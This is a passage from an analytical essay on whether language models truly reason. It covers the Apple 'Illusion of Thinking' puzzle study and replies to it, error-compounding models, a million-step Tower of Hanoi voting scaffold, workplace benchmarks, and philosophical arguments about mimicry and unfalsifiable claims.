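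The researchers compared reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek-R1 alongside DeepSeek-V3. They also tested o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. In three of the puzzles, the solution didn't have to be the shortest possible, but a single illegal move made it wrong.

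On small puzzles, the ordinary models did about as well as the reasoning models or better, and they wrote less. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both scored zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8.

Some of the other results seemed to show more than a high error rate. As the puzzles got harder, the reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought, but near the size where they began to fail completely, the chains got shorter, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle, the models still failed at about the same size. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in a large Hanoi puzzle, but it went wrong by about the fourth move of River Crossing with three pairs, which takes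 only 11 moves.

"The Illusion of Thinking" also examined the solutions Claude tried in its chain of thought. On easy puzzles, it often found the right solution early and then tried wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, it usually found the right one late. On hard ones, it often settled on a wrong answer early and never found the right one.

### The title and the findings

In "The Illusion of Thinking", Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models fail to develop "generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". This is a claim about reliability above a threshold, and it allows that the models may reason below it. The title suggests a broader claim, that the models only appear to think. The researchers also acknowledge that their puzzles represent "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

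The title follows from the findings only if a system that could reason wouldn't fail in this way. But the researchers never say how large a puzzle a reasoner should be able to solve, and they didn't test people. Few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake, and nobody could write out the more than one billion moves that 30 disks require. Eventual failure therefore doesn't show that a system doesn't reason, so the argument has to depend on how early the models failed and what kind of mistakes they made.

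### How small slips add up

Small error rates compound in Hanoi as they do in any long calculation. If a model gets each move right with independent probability p and never corrects a mistake, its chance of solving N disks in the fewest possible moves is p raised to the power 2<sup>N</sup> − 1. The table shows this chance for three values of p:

| Disks | Moves | p = 99% | p = 99.9% | p = 99.99% |
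|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve 77% of puzzles with 8 disks, 60% with 9 and 36% with 10. A graph of its scores would show a collapse, even though its accuracy per move is the same for large and small puzzles.

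In Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 10 disks, the models typically made their first mistake around move 100, which is roughly what one would expect if they got about 1% of moves wrong. At that rate, a model would solve 28% of puzzles with 7 disks and 8% of puzzles with 8.

But the models sometimes failed earlier on larger puzzles. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks and fewer than 50 with 12, which Shojaee and colleagues see as a sign that it applied its strategy inconsistently. A few early failures could easily be chance, because a model that erred at random on 1% of moves would fail within the first 50 in about 40% of attempts. But if the difference holds up on average, the error rate must depend on puzzle size, and the simple formula is wrong.

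The researchers also tested whether the mistakes came from the random choice of tokens. When they had DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token, it solved none of the 8-disk puzzles. With random choice, it solved 18.2% of them. So random choice isn't the main cause of the mistakes, but they could still be slips, because a model can give its highest probability to a wrong move.

Slips in execution can't easily explain the failures on the River Crossing puzzle. If slips were the cause, a model that usually fails by the fourth move would be getting roughly one move in four wrong. At that rate, it's hard to say that the model has a working method and only fails to carry it out.

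### Output limits and impossible crossings

In June 2025, Alex Lawsen replied to the Apple study with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a paper written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Lawsen (2025) argued that the models had run into limits on the length of their answers and that some of the puzzles were impossible. After the reply went viral, Lawsen explained that he had meant it as "obvious satire", as quoted in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025). According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he called it a joke filled with errors. Some of its objections are still sound.

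The argument about length is the weakest. In an early version of the reply, Lawsen assumed that models had to rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, which would use up their tokens at around 7 disks, but they write the list only once. At about 10 tokens per move, the limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, which need about 41,000, but not for 13, which need 82,000. In the corrected version, Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before that point, but suggests that they chose to stop early, and quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

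That may explain some unfinished lists, but it doesn't explain wrong moves near the start of a list. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues point out that in the 8-disk Hanoi puzzle, the first mistake came after about 40 of the 255 moves. They also dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks, whose solutions might not have fitted.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the argument about length. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, then gave it the resulting position and asked for the next few. It had ten attempts at each size from 3 to 10 disks, and it still failed consistently from about 8 disks. Its answers to each request also got shorter once the puzzle was too hard, although no request required a long answer. So, at least for this model, the limit on length wasn't the main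 problem.

The researchers also had two copies of the model take turns. This worked even worse, and the copies already struggled with 4 disks. In most attempts they made only legal moves but shuffled the disks back and forth without getting anywhere, which looks like a failure to plan. However, both tests started the model partway through a solution, where it had to work out the next move from the position. This may be harder than continuing a list it has already begun.

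The objection about impossible puzzles is correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues included such puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure. They have since removed these puzzles, but say their conclusion stands because the models were already failing with three pairs, where a solution exists.

That is true of the models they tested, but not of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it only solvable crossings, and it had little trouble with two or three pairs in a boat for two. With a boat for four, it solved puzzles with 100 pairs, but the hardest puzzle had only five pairs and a boat for three.

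With a boat that holds four, the puzzle is easy for any number of pairs. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back for a third, and so on, which keeps every actor with their own agent. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings. Success is good evidence that the model can find a simple rule and follow it for nearly 200 moves. It is weaker evidence that the model can search for a solution when no such rule exists, as with five pairs and a boat for three.

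### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution to Hanoi with 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models that had failed in the Apple study, was among those that almost always got this right, using under 5,000 tokens. He ran only a few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for the Tower of Hanoi are probably in the training data, so writing one doesn't require understanding the puzzle. They compare the models to a student who complains about integrating by hand in an exam when software could give the answer. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to test whether the student understands the method. Shojaee and colleagues also cite Searle's Chinese room to argue that someone can use a tool well without understanding the problem.

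The comparison with the student works only if she uses software that somebody else wrote. If she wrote a correct integration program herself, the teacher would have good reason to think she understood integration, unless she had copied it from a book. A model may well have learned the Hanoi program from a book. Even so, the program shows that the model has a correct plan and can state it. This matters for deciding what kind of mistake the model makes when it writes out the moves.

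Lawrence Chan of the evaluation group METR thinks a model that writes less when a puzzle gets very large may be showing good judgement, according to The Decoder's summary of his essay. His reason is that listing thousands of moves by hand is a poor way to solve the puzzle. He also asks why we should judge the language model alone when chatbots such as ChatGPT come with tools for running code.

His point about judgement is fair when a model writes that it is stopping and offers a program instead. A model that gives a wrong list without comment has judged badly, even if it was sensible not to write a longer one. Whether to allow tools depends on what is being tested. Someone who wants to know whether ChatGPT can solve the puzzle should let it run code, but the claim that models only mimic reasoning is about what the language model itself does.

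### Planning and execution

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that Shojaee and colleagues mistook failures of execution, meaning errors in carrying out a plan, for failures of reasoning. If a model makes 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, they say, it evidently has the right plan, and it goes wrong later because more moves create more chances for error.

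To study execution alone, they designed a task that requires no planning and no knowledge beyond the prompt. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 23 and "grape" is −8, the total after both words is 15. Each word determines the next step, so the model doesn't have to decide what to do.

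In the main test, the models had to answer without writing out any working. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Poor planning can't explain these failures, so failing on a long task isn't enough to show that a model can't plan.

Under the simple assumption that each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is

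H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance (s = 0.5) of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% the length rises to about 693 steps, and at 99.99% to about 6,931. A small improvement in accuracy per step therefore lets a model complete much longer tasks, though it would hardly change the model's score on a benchmark of short questions.

However, Sinha and colleagues found that the assumption of a constant error rate was wrong. The models they tested became more likely to get each step wrong as the task went on. To find out why, they rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation so that a chosen share were wrong. A model was more likely to get the next step wrong when more of its earlier answers were wrong. This also happened with very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

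People usually get better at a repetitive task with practice, but a system trained to continue text might well get worse, because a text full of wrong sums is likely to contain more of them. So the explanation that answers one criticism of the models gives some support to another, that ordinary language models partly imitate the preceding text even when they have everything they need to get the next step right.

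Reasoning models didn't have the problem. With thinking turned on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training by reward steers a model toward the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Another possibility is that these models ignored their earlier answers, since their chains of thought didn't refer back to them.

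The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn and get the total right at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even the largest ordinary models did no more than six. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Looking up and adding numbers is easier than Hanoi, though, because the additions can be done in any order, while each Hanoi move depends on the position left by the previous one.

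The distinction also helps explain why the models did no better when given an algorithm. If a model already knows how to solve Hanoi, giving it the algorithm won't reduce its slips. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the same thing happened in Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar. But the algorithm they supplied was to try every possible move and backtrack from dead ends. This doesn't identify the right move, so the model still had to search, and writing out the search would take far more steps than the solution. The Checker Jumping result therefore isn't good evidence that models fail even when they only have to follow instructions.

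### Errors that build up

Raju and Netrapalli, who blame noise for failures on long tasks, found that independent slips fitted their data badly. They derived a different curve in these steps:

1. They compare the real model with an ideal one that never makes a mistake. Just before each token, the two differ by some error, which is a list of numbers like the ones a transformer uses internally.
2. The model writes a wrong token if the error is larger than a certain threshold.
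3. The error can point in q different directions, one for each plausible way of going wrong, and its size in each direction varies at random around zero.
4. The typical size of the error grows in proportion to the length of the task, c. The model's attention is slightly off in the same way each time it processes the same few symbols, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

The accuracy, a, is then

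a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc<sup>2</sup>)) / Γ(q/2)

where r measures the amount of noise, Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. When q is 2, this simplifies to a = 1 − e<sup>−1/(rc²)</sup>. The table compares this curve, for r = 0.0001, with independent slips that give the same accuracy at a length of 100:

| Length of task | Errors that build up | Independent slips |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
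| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

When errors build up, a model is nearly perfect on short tasks, then gets worse quickly as tasks get longer. This looks even more like a sudden collapse than the decline caused by independent errors, but the formula contains no point at which the model stops reasoning.

The researchers designed their version of Hanoi to remove the need for planning. The model had to list the first c moves for 10 disks, and the prompt specified which disk to move each time. The rule is to write the move's number in binary and find the rightmost 1, whose position gives the disk. Move 12 is 1100, so the third-smallest disk moves. The researchers also labelled the disks in random order so that a memorized solution wouldn't help. Accuracy still collapsed on long lists, and the decline followed the formula.

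The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspect the model used different methods for different lengths. When they made it split the numbers into digits and follow one fixed method, its accuracy fitted the formula. This exception supports critics who say models apply their methods inconsistently, since a careful pupil would use column addition for numbers of any length.

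Another of their experiments supports the idea that noise causes many of the errors. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying, so that 7,869 became 7x<sup>3</sup> + 8x<sup>2</sup> + 6x + 9, which labels each digit with its place. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. Flash evidently could multiply, but it had trouble keeping track of which digit was which.

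### A million moves without a mistake

If the models fail at Hanoi because they slip, catching the slips should let them solve much larger puzzles. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this approach to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, non-reasoning OpenAI model.

Their program requested each move separately. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position. The program discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. It repeated each request until one answer had three more votes than any other, then moved on to the next step.

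If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion votes. The chance of getting through all million steps is then about 99.9%. Without voting, it would be practically zero.

The system solved the puzzle without error. In preliminary tests, the error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew, so the moves in a large puzzle are apparently no harder than those in a small one. This is strong evidence that models fail at long Hanoi puzzles because of the number of moves, not because any single move is too hard for them.

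But much of the success was due to the scaffold, the ordinary program around the model, which divided the task into steps, stored the position, counted the votes and discarded suspicious answers. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy, because they wanted to study execution alone. A model could probably have supplied it, since it is the one language models most often suggest, but it is also a standard solution to a famous puzzle. The model only had to apply a given rule to a given position, which it usually did correctly.

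We credit a mathematician with a long calculation even if she uses paper for the intermediate results and checks everything twice. But she decides to do this herself because she knows she makes mistakes, whereas in the million-step experiment the researchers made that decision. A model that detected its own unreliability and set up the checks itself would deserve more of the credit, as would one that chose to write a program instead of listing the moves.

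Voting also works only if the wrong answers vary. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried a similar method on Checker Jumping, and it failed. The models got most steps right nearly every time, but on a few steps they were wrong more than half the time and tended to give the same wrong answer. Adding votes makes such an answer more likely to win.

The mistakes on those steps were mostly copying errors. The model had to write out the whole row after each move, and o4-mini would leave out one red checker from a long run of identical ones, while GPT-5.2 would add a blue one, as if they had lost count. Different models also had trouble with different steps. So these errors are neither random slips nor failures to understand the puzzle.

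Pushkin and Abbé got much better results by having the model predict eight moves ahead from several recent positions and combining the predictions. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs this way, whereas voting on single moves never solved it. This again shows that the models could often get the hard steps right under better conditions.

### When failure shows that an ability is missing

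Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, which is knowing the rules of a language, from performance, which is using them on a particular occasion. English grammar allows "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", but most speakers get lost in it. They can follow "The mouse the cat bit died" without much trouble, and with a pencil they can work out who did what in the longer sentence, so their difficulty comes from limited memory rather than ignorance of the rule. A good logician who drops a "not" when tired makes the same kind of performance error.

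But people can use the distinction between competence and performance to excuse every mistake, and then no amount of failure would count against a claim of competence. Anyone claiming competence therefore needs positive evidence, such as success on shorter versions of the task, on single steps, or with help that doesn't give away the answer. If a system keeps failing under those conditions, the best explanation is that it lacks the ability.

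There is good evidence that models are competent at Hanoi. They can write a correct program for the puzzle, they solve small versions, and a small model can play the large version one move at a time. Most of their failures on long lists of moves therefore look like execution errors. But the two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in loops with only a few disks, and Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini's errors in Hanoi usually came from choosing the wrong move rather than writing down the position incorrectly. It sometimes misapplied the strategy even when it had it.

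River Crossing supports the critics better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at an 11-move version, and in one attempt with only two pairs it wrongly identified a rule violation. It could not reliably apply the rule about actors and agents even to a single position, which is good evidence that it lacked an ability the puzzle requires. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, released a little later, solved the same small crossings, so the evidence is about particular models, not language models in general.

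### Newer models, on puzzles and at work

The models in the Apple study are now old. GPT-5.2, one of the models Pushkin and Abbé tested, solved Checker Jumping with 17 checkers of each colour in 80% of runs. That takes 323 moves, whereas the older models were already failing at 24. However, GPT-5.2 had the strategy in its prompt and a scaffold to combine its predictions, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

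Later models have done very well on other puzzles. *GPT-6 Astra*, from OpenAI, reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the player has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out how to solve them. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. These results are strong evidence against the idea that language models can't solve unfamiliar kinds of puzzle. They don't show how long a list of Hanoi moves GPT-6 Astra could write without a mistake.

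Their results on ordinary professional work are less impressive. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on regular tasks of employees at Epoch AI, a research group, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background and use tools, and the researchers judged the results by the standards they apply to people. In an earlier attempt, in February 2026, AI had failed every task that one of Epoch's researchers took from his own job. By October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, although one of them was almost perfect on ARC-AGI-3.

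The following month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported on six models, including two newer ones. None met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

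Compounding slips don't explain the main weaknesses Hong describes. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet similarly settled on an early wrong answer to a hard puzzle, though a puzzle has one clear goal and a research project often doesn't.

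These are faults of judgement, and voting on single steps wouldn't correct them. But they are poor evidence that the models don't reason, because bad reasoning is still reasoning, and many people who reason well wouldn't meet Epoch's standard either. The results support a narrower reliability claim, that current models can't yet do this work to an employee's standard. Because the claim names the tasks and the standard, a later model's results could prove it wrong.

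## Arguments that no test result could change

Some arguments for the mimicry charge name no task and no standard, so a model's results can't affect them. The most common is the redescription argument, which infers that a model doesn't reason from the fact that we can describe its workings as statistics:

1. Everything a language model does consists of calculating next-token probabilities and picking tokens.
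2. Calculating probabilities and picking tokens is not reasoning.
3. Therefore, a language model does not reason.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't count against the argument that language models can't reason because they write one token at a time, since the models wrote the proof that way too. The argument depends on the claim that a process we can describe this way can't also be reasoning.

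### Language models as Markov processes

Højer states the argument mathematically by treating a language model as a Markov process, a system whose next state depends only on its present state and possibly on chance. The state is the text the model is working from, up to the longest text it can take in. Højer says that output resembling reasoning reflects statistical regularities in what the model has learned "rather than the implementation of explicit logical mechanisms".

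*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that any model with a finite vocabulary that writes by predicting the next token from a limited stretch of text is equivalent to a Markov process. The proof assumes nothing about what happens inside the network.

The paper illustrates this with a tiny model that takes up to three digits, each 0 or 1, and outputs the next one. It has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible states, one for each sequence of one, two or three digits. In its training sequence, each new digit is 0 if the previous three add up to an even number and 1 if they add up to an odd one. For example, the digits of 011 add up to 2, so the next digit is 0. Adding that 0 to the end and dropping the oldest digit gives the state 110.

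You could write this rule as a table with one line for each possible group of three digits. A system could produce the right digits by memorizing the table or by adding the digits and checking whether the total is even. The Markov description is the same either way, so it can't show which method the system uses. If the rule depended on the previous 50 digits, the table would need about 10<sup>15</sup> lines, while adding would still be simple.

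Zekri and colleagues calculate that the table for GPT-3 would have about 10<sup>9632</sup> nonzero entries. The model learned from about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> tokens, so it must fill in nearly all of the table by generalising. A crude rule that always favours common words would also fill the table, so filling it isn't by itself evidence of reasoning.

### Theorem provers and brains

Suppose a computer with one megabyte of memory runs a program that searches for proofs by repeatedly applying modus ponens to a list of axioms. The memory holds 8 million bits, so it has 2<sup>8,000,000</sup> possible states, and each leads to exactly one next state. The running program is therefore also a Markov process, with probabilities that are all 0 or 1. Yet it follows explicit rules of logic, which Højer says language models lack. Someone might still deny that the program reasons, as many people would deny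 that a pocket calculator does, but they would need a reason other than that it is a Markov process.

Randomness doesn't distinguish the two cases. The program could choose at random which axiom to try next, and a language model that always picks its most probable token uses no randomness.

A brain probably fits the description too. What you think next depends on the present state of your neurons, on incoming signals and perhaps on chance. Yesterday's conversation can affect it only through traces that remain in your brain or surroundings. A brain doesn't have a tidy list of states, but Højer's general definition doesn't require one. If fitting this description showed that a system doesn't reason, people wouldn't reason either.

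Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this kind of inference the "Redescription Fallacy". A piano can produce harmony even though we can describe what it does as hammers striking strings. They allow that such an argument could work if a critic also showed that this type of system can't do the thing in question. Merrill and Sabharwal's result about the five cups proves something like this for transformers that write no steps. Højer has no comparable proof for reasoning. He says nobody knows whether language models can, in principle, enforce logical structure, and cites research that suggests they can't.

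### The lack of a guarantee

Højer's best reply is that nothing in a model's training guarantees logical consistency. A model is trained to match text, and it can do this well while sometimes accepting "if p, then q" and p but rejecting q. He says that when a model is consistent, the consistency comes from regularities in the data, so we can't count on it for the next input.

This matters to anyone who relies on a model, but it is a claim about reliability, with the strictest possible standard: no errors on any input. Højer's evidence that models violate logic comes from studies of failures, including both Apple papers, so it concerns how often particular models went wrong. People have no guarantee of consistency either, so a definition of reasoning that required one would exclude every logician, though it could include the theorem-proving program.

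A guarantee can also come from outside the reasoner. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative said they had "full confidence" in the Riemann proof the day after its release. Lean had checked every step, so their confidence didn't depend on how Anthropic trained the model. A mathematician can get the same guarantee by having Lean check her work, and nobody would conclude that she hadn't reasoned.

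Højer might answer that consistent output isn't enough, since he thinks measuring a model's invariance would show only that its output is stable. His case would then rest on his definition of reasoning as logical and systematic "thinking". He proposes calling what models do "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample. But philosophers such as Boghossian use "inference" for reasoning itself, so the change of word doesn't settle whether models reason. Højer still has to explain why a Markov process can't think, if a brain may be one.

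### Trained only to imitate

A related argument is that a model can only imitate because it learned by imitating human text. That description of training is no longer accurate for reasoning models, which are also rewarded for correct answers. Even when a model is trained only on prediction, that goal doesn't determine what the model learns to do to meet it. In the example with the 0s and 1s, a model could predict the next digit by memorizing or by adding. Millière and Buckner argue that a model's design, size, training data and learning objective often aren't enough to establish what it can do, so researchers also have to study the trained model's behaviour and inner workings.

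Grzankowski and colleagues point out that "next-token prediction" covers many different tasks. Completing "2 + 2 =" is arithmetic, and completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is logic. A model may fail to learn logic from such examples, but the training goal doesn't prevent it from doing so.

Arguments based on a model's origin or machinery differ from arguments based on its failures on slightly changed tasks. For example, in an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate, because that boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models kept giving this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died in the crash. That is evidence that they matched the question to a familiar riddle, though people make a similar mistake when they say how many animals Moses took on the Ark without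 noticing that it was Noah's. An argument from such failures gets weaker if later models stop making them, but an argument from origin or machinery doesn't.

Some critics argue that training already explains a model's answers, so we don't need to suppose that it reasons. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this argument works only if the two explanations compete and the one about training is better. Often they don't compete. A student may write "42" both because certain neurons fired and because she worked out the sum. The training explanation is simpler, but it fits right and wrong answers equally well, so it doesn't help predict which a model will give.

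McCoy and colleagues correctly predicted from GPT-4's training that it would decode common letter shifts better than rare ones. A model with the same training could have learned a general decoding method, so their prediction also depended on a claim about how GPT-4 decodes text, which the experiment could have refuted.

Other critics argue that a model's history rules out an ability, however well the model performs. Bender and colleagues made this argument about meaning. To extend it to reasoning, a critic would have to show that reasoning requires a particular history that the model lacks. Grzankowski and colleagues think such requirements are hard to establish while cognitive science is so unsettled.

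A model's training is sometimes a good reason to doubt what its output seems to show. If a model reports that it feels sad, its training on people's descriptions of sadness may fully explain the report, as Grzankowski and colleagues accept. A model can give such a report without being sad, but it can't produce a valid new proof just by describing what proofs are like.

### Asking what would change the critic's mind

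Some of these arguments may get their appeal from the intuition behind Searle's rainstorm example, that a simulated storm makes nobody wet, even if the speaker never mentions it. One way to check is to ask what result would make the speaker withdraw the claim, and whether the speaker kept it after that result came. If no performance and no discovery about a model's inner workings would count against the claim, it must rest on something else, perhaps a definition, an argument like Searle's, or only a feeling that a simulation can't be the real thing.

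The table applies this check to six quotations. One is by Mehrdad Farajtabar, senior author of *GSM-Symbolic*, whom the scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus quotes in *LLMs don’t do formal reasoning*. Another is from Marcus's *Math is hard* (2023), where he argues that multiplication has to be exact, so a model that gets 70% of products right hasn't mastered it. The quotation from Freire and colleagues is about claims that models have intentions. It mentions the ELIZA effect, the tendency to see more understanding in a program than its mechanisms justify.

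| Quotation | What would count against it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| "not grounded in communicative intent" (Bender and colleagues, 2021) | A different kind of training, but no test score | In 2026, Mitchell said the phrase "stochastic parrot" doesn't apply to AI systems built with language models |
| "they still don't truly understand multiplication" (Marcus, 2023) | Exact answers on large multiplications | In October 2024, he reported that o1 still failed on large ones |
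| "no evidence of formal reasoning in language models" (Farajtabar, 2024) | Steady scores when names change or irrelevant remarks appear | In a 2026 replication, GPT-4o's drop disappeared once clauses that might matter were removed |
| "statistical pattern matchers" (Højer, 2025) | No test score, since he takes consistency to show only stability | The proofs of 2026 leave the argument untouched |
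| "often a sign of overfitting to common patterns" (*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, 2025) | Success on unfamiliar problems without added tools | In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem |
| "Improved performance could instead strengthen the ELIZA effect" (Freire and colleagues, 2026) | Evidence about inner workings | Researchers have traced intermediate steps in some models, though not intentions |

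*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, from December 2025, argues that language models only appear to perform abduction, which is reasoning from an effect to its likely cause, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it rained. The paper says that when a model outperforms people, this is often a sign of overfitting. But a system that overfits does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, so success on new problems is evidence against overfitting. The paper also says that adding an "abduction engine" to a model "would only reinforce our point", because the model would have needed help.

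The remaining test is success on unfamiliar problems without added tools. The paper suggests such a test when it says that people can adapt to a puzzle with a new twist while a model may fail, but it doesn't say how different the puzzle would have to be. Grzankowski and colleagues think critics who argue from failures should be ready to answer this. Without an answer, critics can attribute any success to something similar in the training data. In the paper's favour, it is explicitly about current models and takes no position on future systems, so a later system's success wouldn't refute it.

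A claim that no test result could count against may still be true, as it is true that bachelors are unmarried. But test results can't support such a claim either. Højer cites models' failures as evidence that they don't reason, yet he says success would show only stability. He could consistently argue from his definition alone, but then the failures would be irrelevant.

### Tests named in advance

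Chatbots now pass Bender and Koller's test of giving advice about a bear, but Bender still describes ChatGPT as statistical imitation. This isn't a contradiction, because the test was for systems trained only to predict text, and ChatGPT had other training too. But for the same reason, the argument behind the test doesn't support her claim about ChatGPT.

Marcus set his tests in response to Elon Musk, who had said in May 2022 that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad abilities, by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered Musk a bet and named five things that he predicted AI wouldn't be able to do in 2029. One was to turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus would lose if AI managed at least three of the five (The Next Web, 2022). Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) wrote that other experts'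 support had raised the stake to $500,000 but that Musk had not responded. The proof test appeared again in a bet between Marcus and Brundage, a policy researcher who had worked at OpenAI (Marcus and Brundage, 2024).

The Riemann proof comes close to meeting this test, but the test is to translate arbitrary existing proofs, and Alpöge and Claude produced one new proof in Lean. At 17.4 million lines, it is more than eight times as long as mathlib, the library of formal mathematics that Lean users built over several years, although Alpöge has said that most of it is probably unnecessary. Marcus's tests were also about AGI, so he wouldn't have to say that models reason if one passed.

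Two days after the announcement, Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). But he argued that Claude couldn't have found the proof alone, because Alpöge had guided it for months and the work relied heavily on Lean and mathlib. He compared it to Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by brute force but led to little else.

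The comparison is partly fair. Mathematics is unusual in that a program can check every step of a proof, so success there may not carry over to medicine or business. But brute force is a poor explanation, because a blind search would have far too many possible proofs to try. Human guidance isn't always necessary. Quanta Magazine reports that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem in one shot, though the Riemann hypothesis was a far harder target. Even if Marcus is right about the guidance and the tools, Claude may still have reasoned, just as a mathematician may reason with a colleague's advice and a proof checker.

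To judge OpenAI's October release, Marcus (2026) also asked in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* how often the model had failed, how OpenAI had trained it, and whether the model wrote each proof in one go or in repeated rounds. He thought the system could be a step toward AGI or only a clever use of Lean. The answers could count for or against his view, so his view doesn't depend on the wetness intuition.

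The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who isn't a critic of this kind, wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that OpenAI had solved a problem he hadn't necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime, and that such expectations "now have to be revised". He still doubted that models were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because models that good and that fast would have produced a flood of results. He stated this argument clearly enough for events to count against it. Two months later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which weakens the argument but doesn't prove that models excel at everything.

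Other critics questioned whether the Riemann proof was a proof at all. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something people can share and understand and that gives them insight. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had already tied proof to human readers in 1979. Like theirs, this objection concerns whether readers can follow the proof, not whether the model reasoned.

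### Defenders and correct answers

Defenders of language models should also have to say what would change their minds. Someone who says "it got the answer right, so it reasoned" ignores how the answer was produced, since Block's lookup machine would also get it right. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which neural networks learned random labels for millions of examples. There was no principle to learn, so the networks must have memorized the labels. Millière and Buckner suggest starting from the assumption that a language model only retrieves stored answers and then looking for evidence against it, much as psychologists start with the simplest explanation of an animal's behaviour. They conclude that language models do more than retrieve, because the models can combine patterns flexibly to produce new output.

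A new proof is good evidence against simple retrieval, but it doesn't show how the model found each step. Anyone who claims the model used a general method should accept evidence against that claim, such as a finding that changing the method's intermediate results inside the model never changes the answer.

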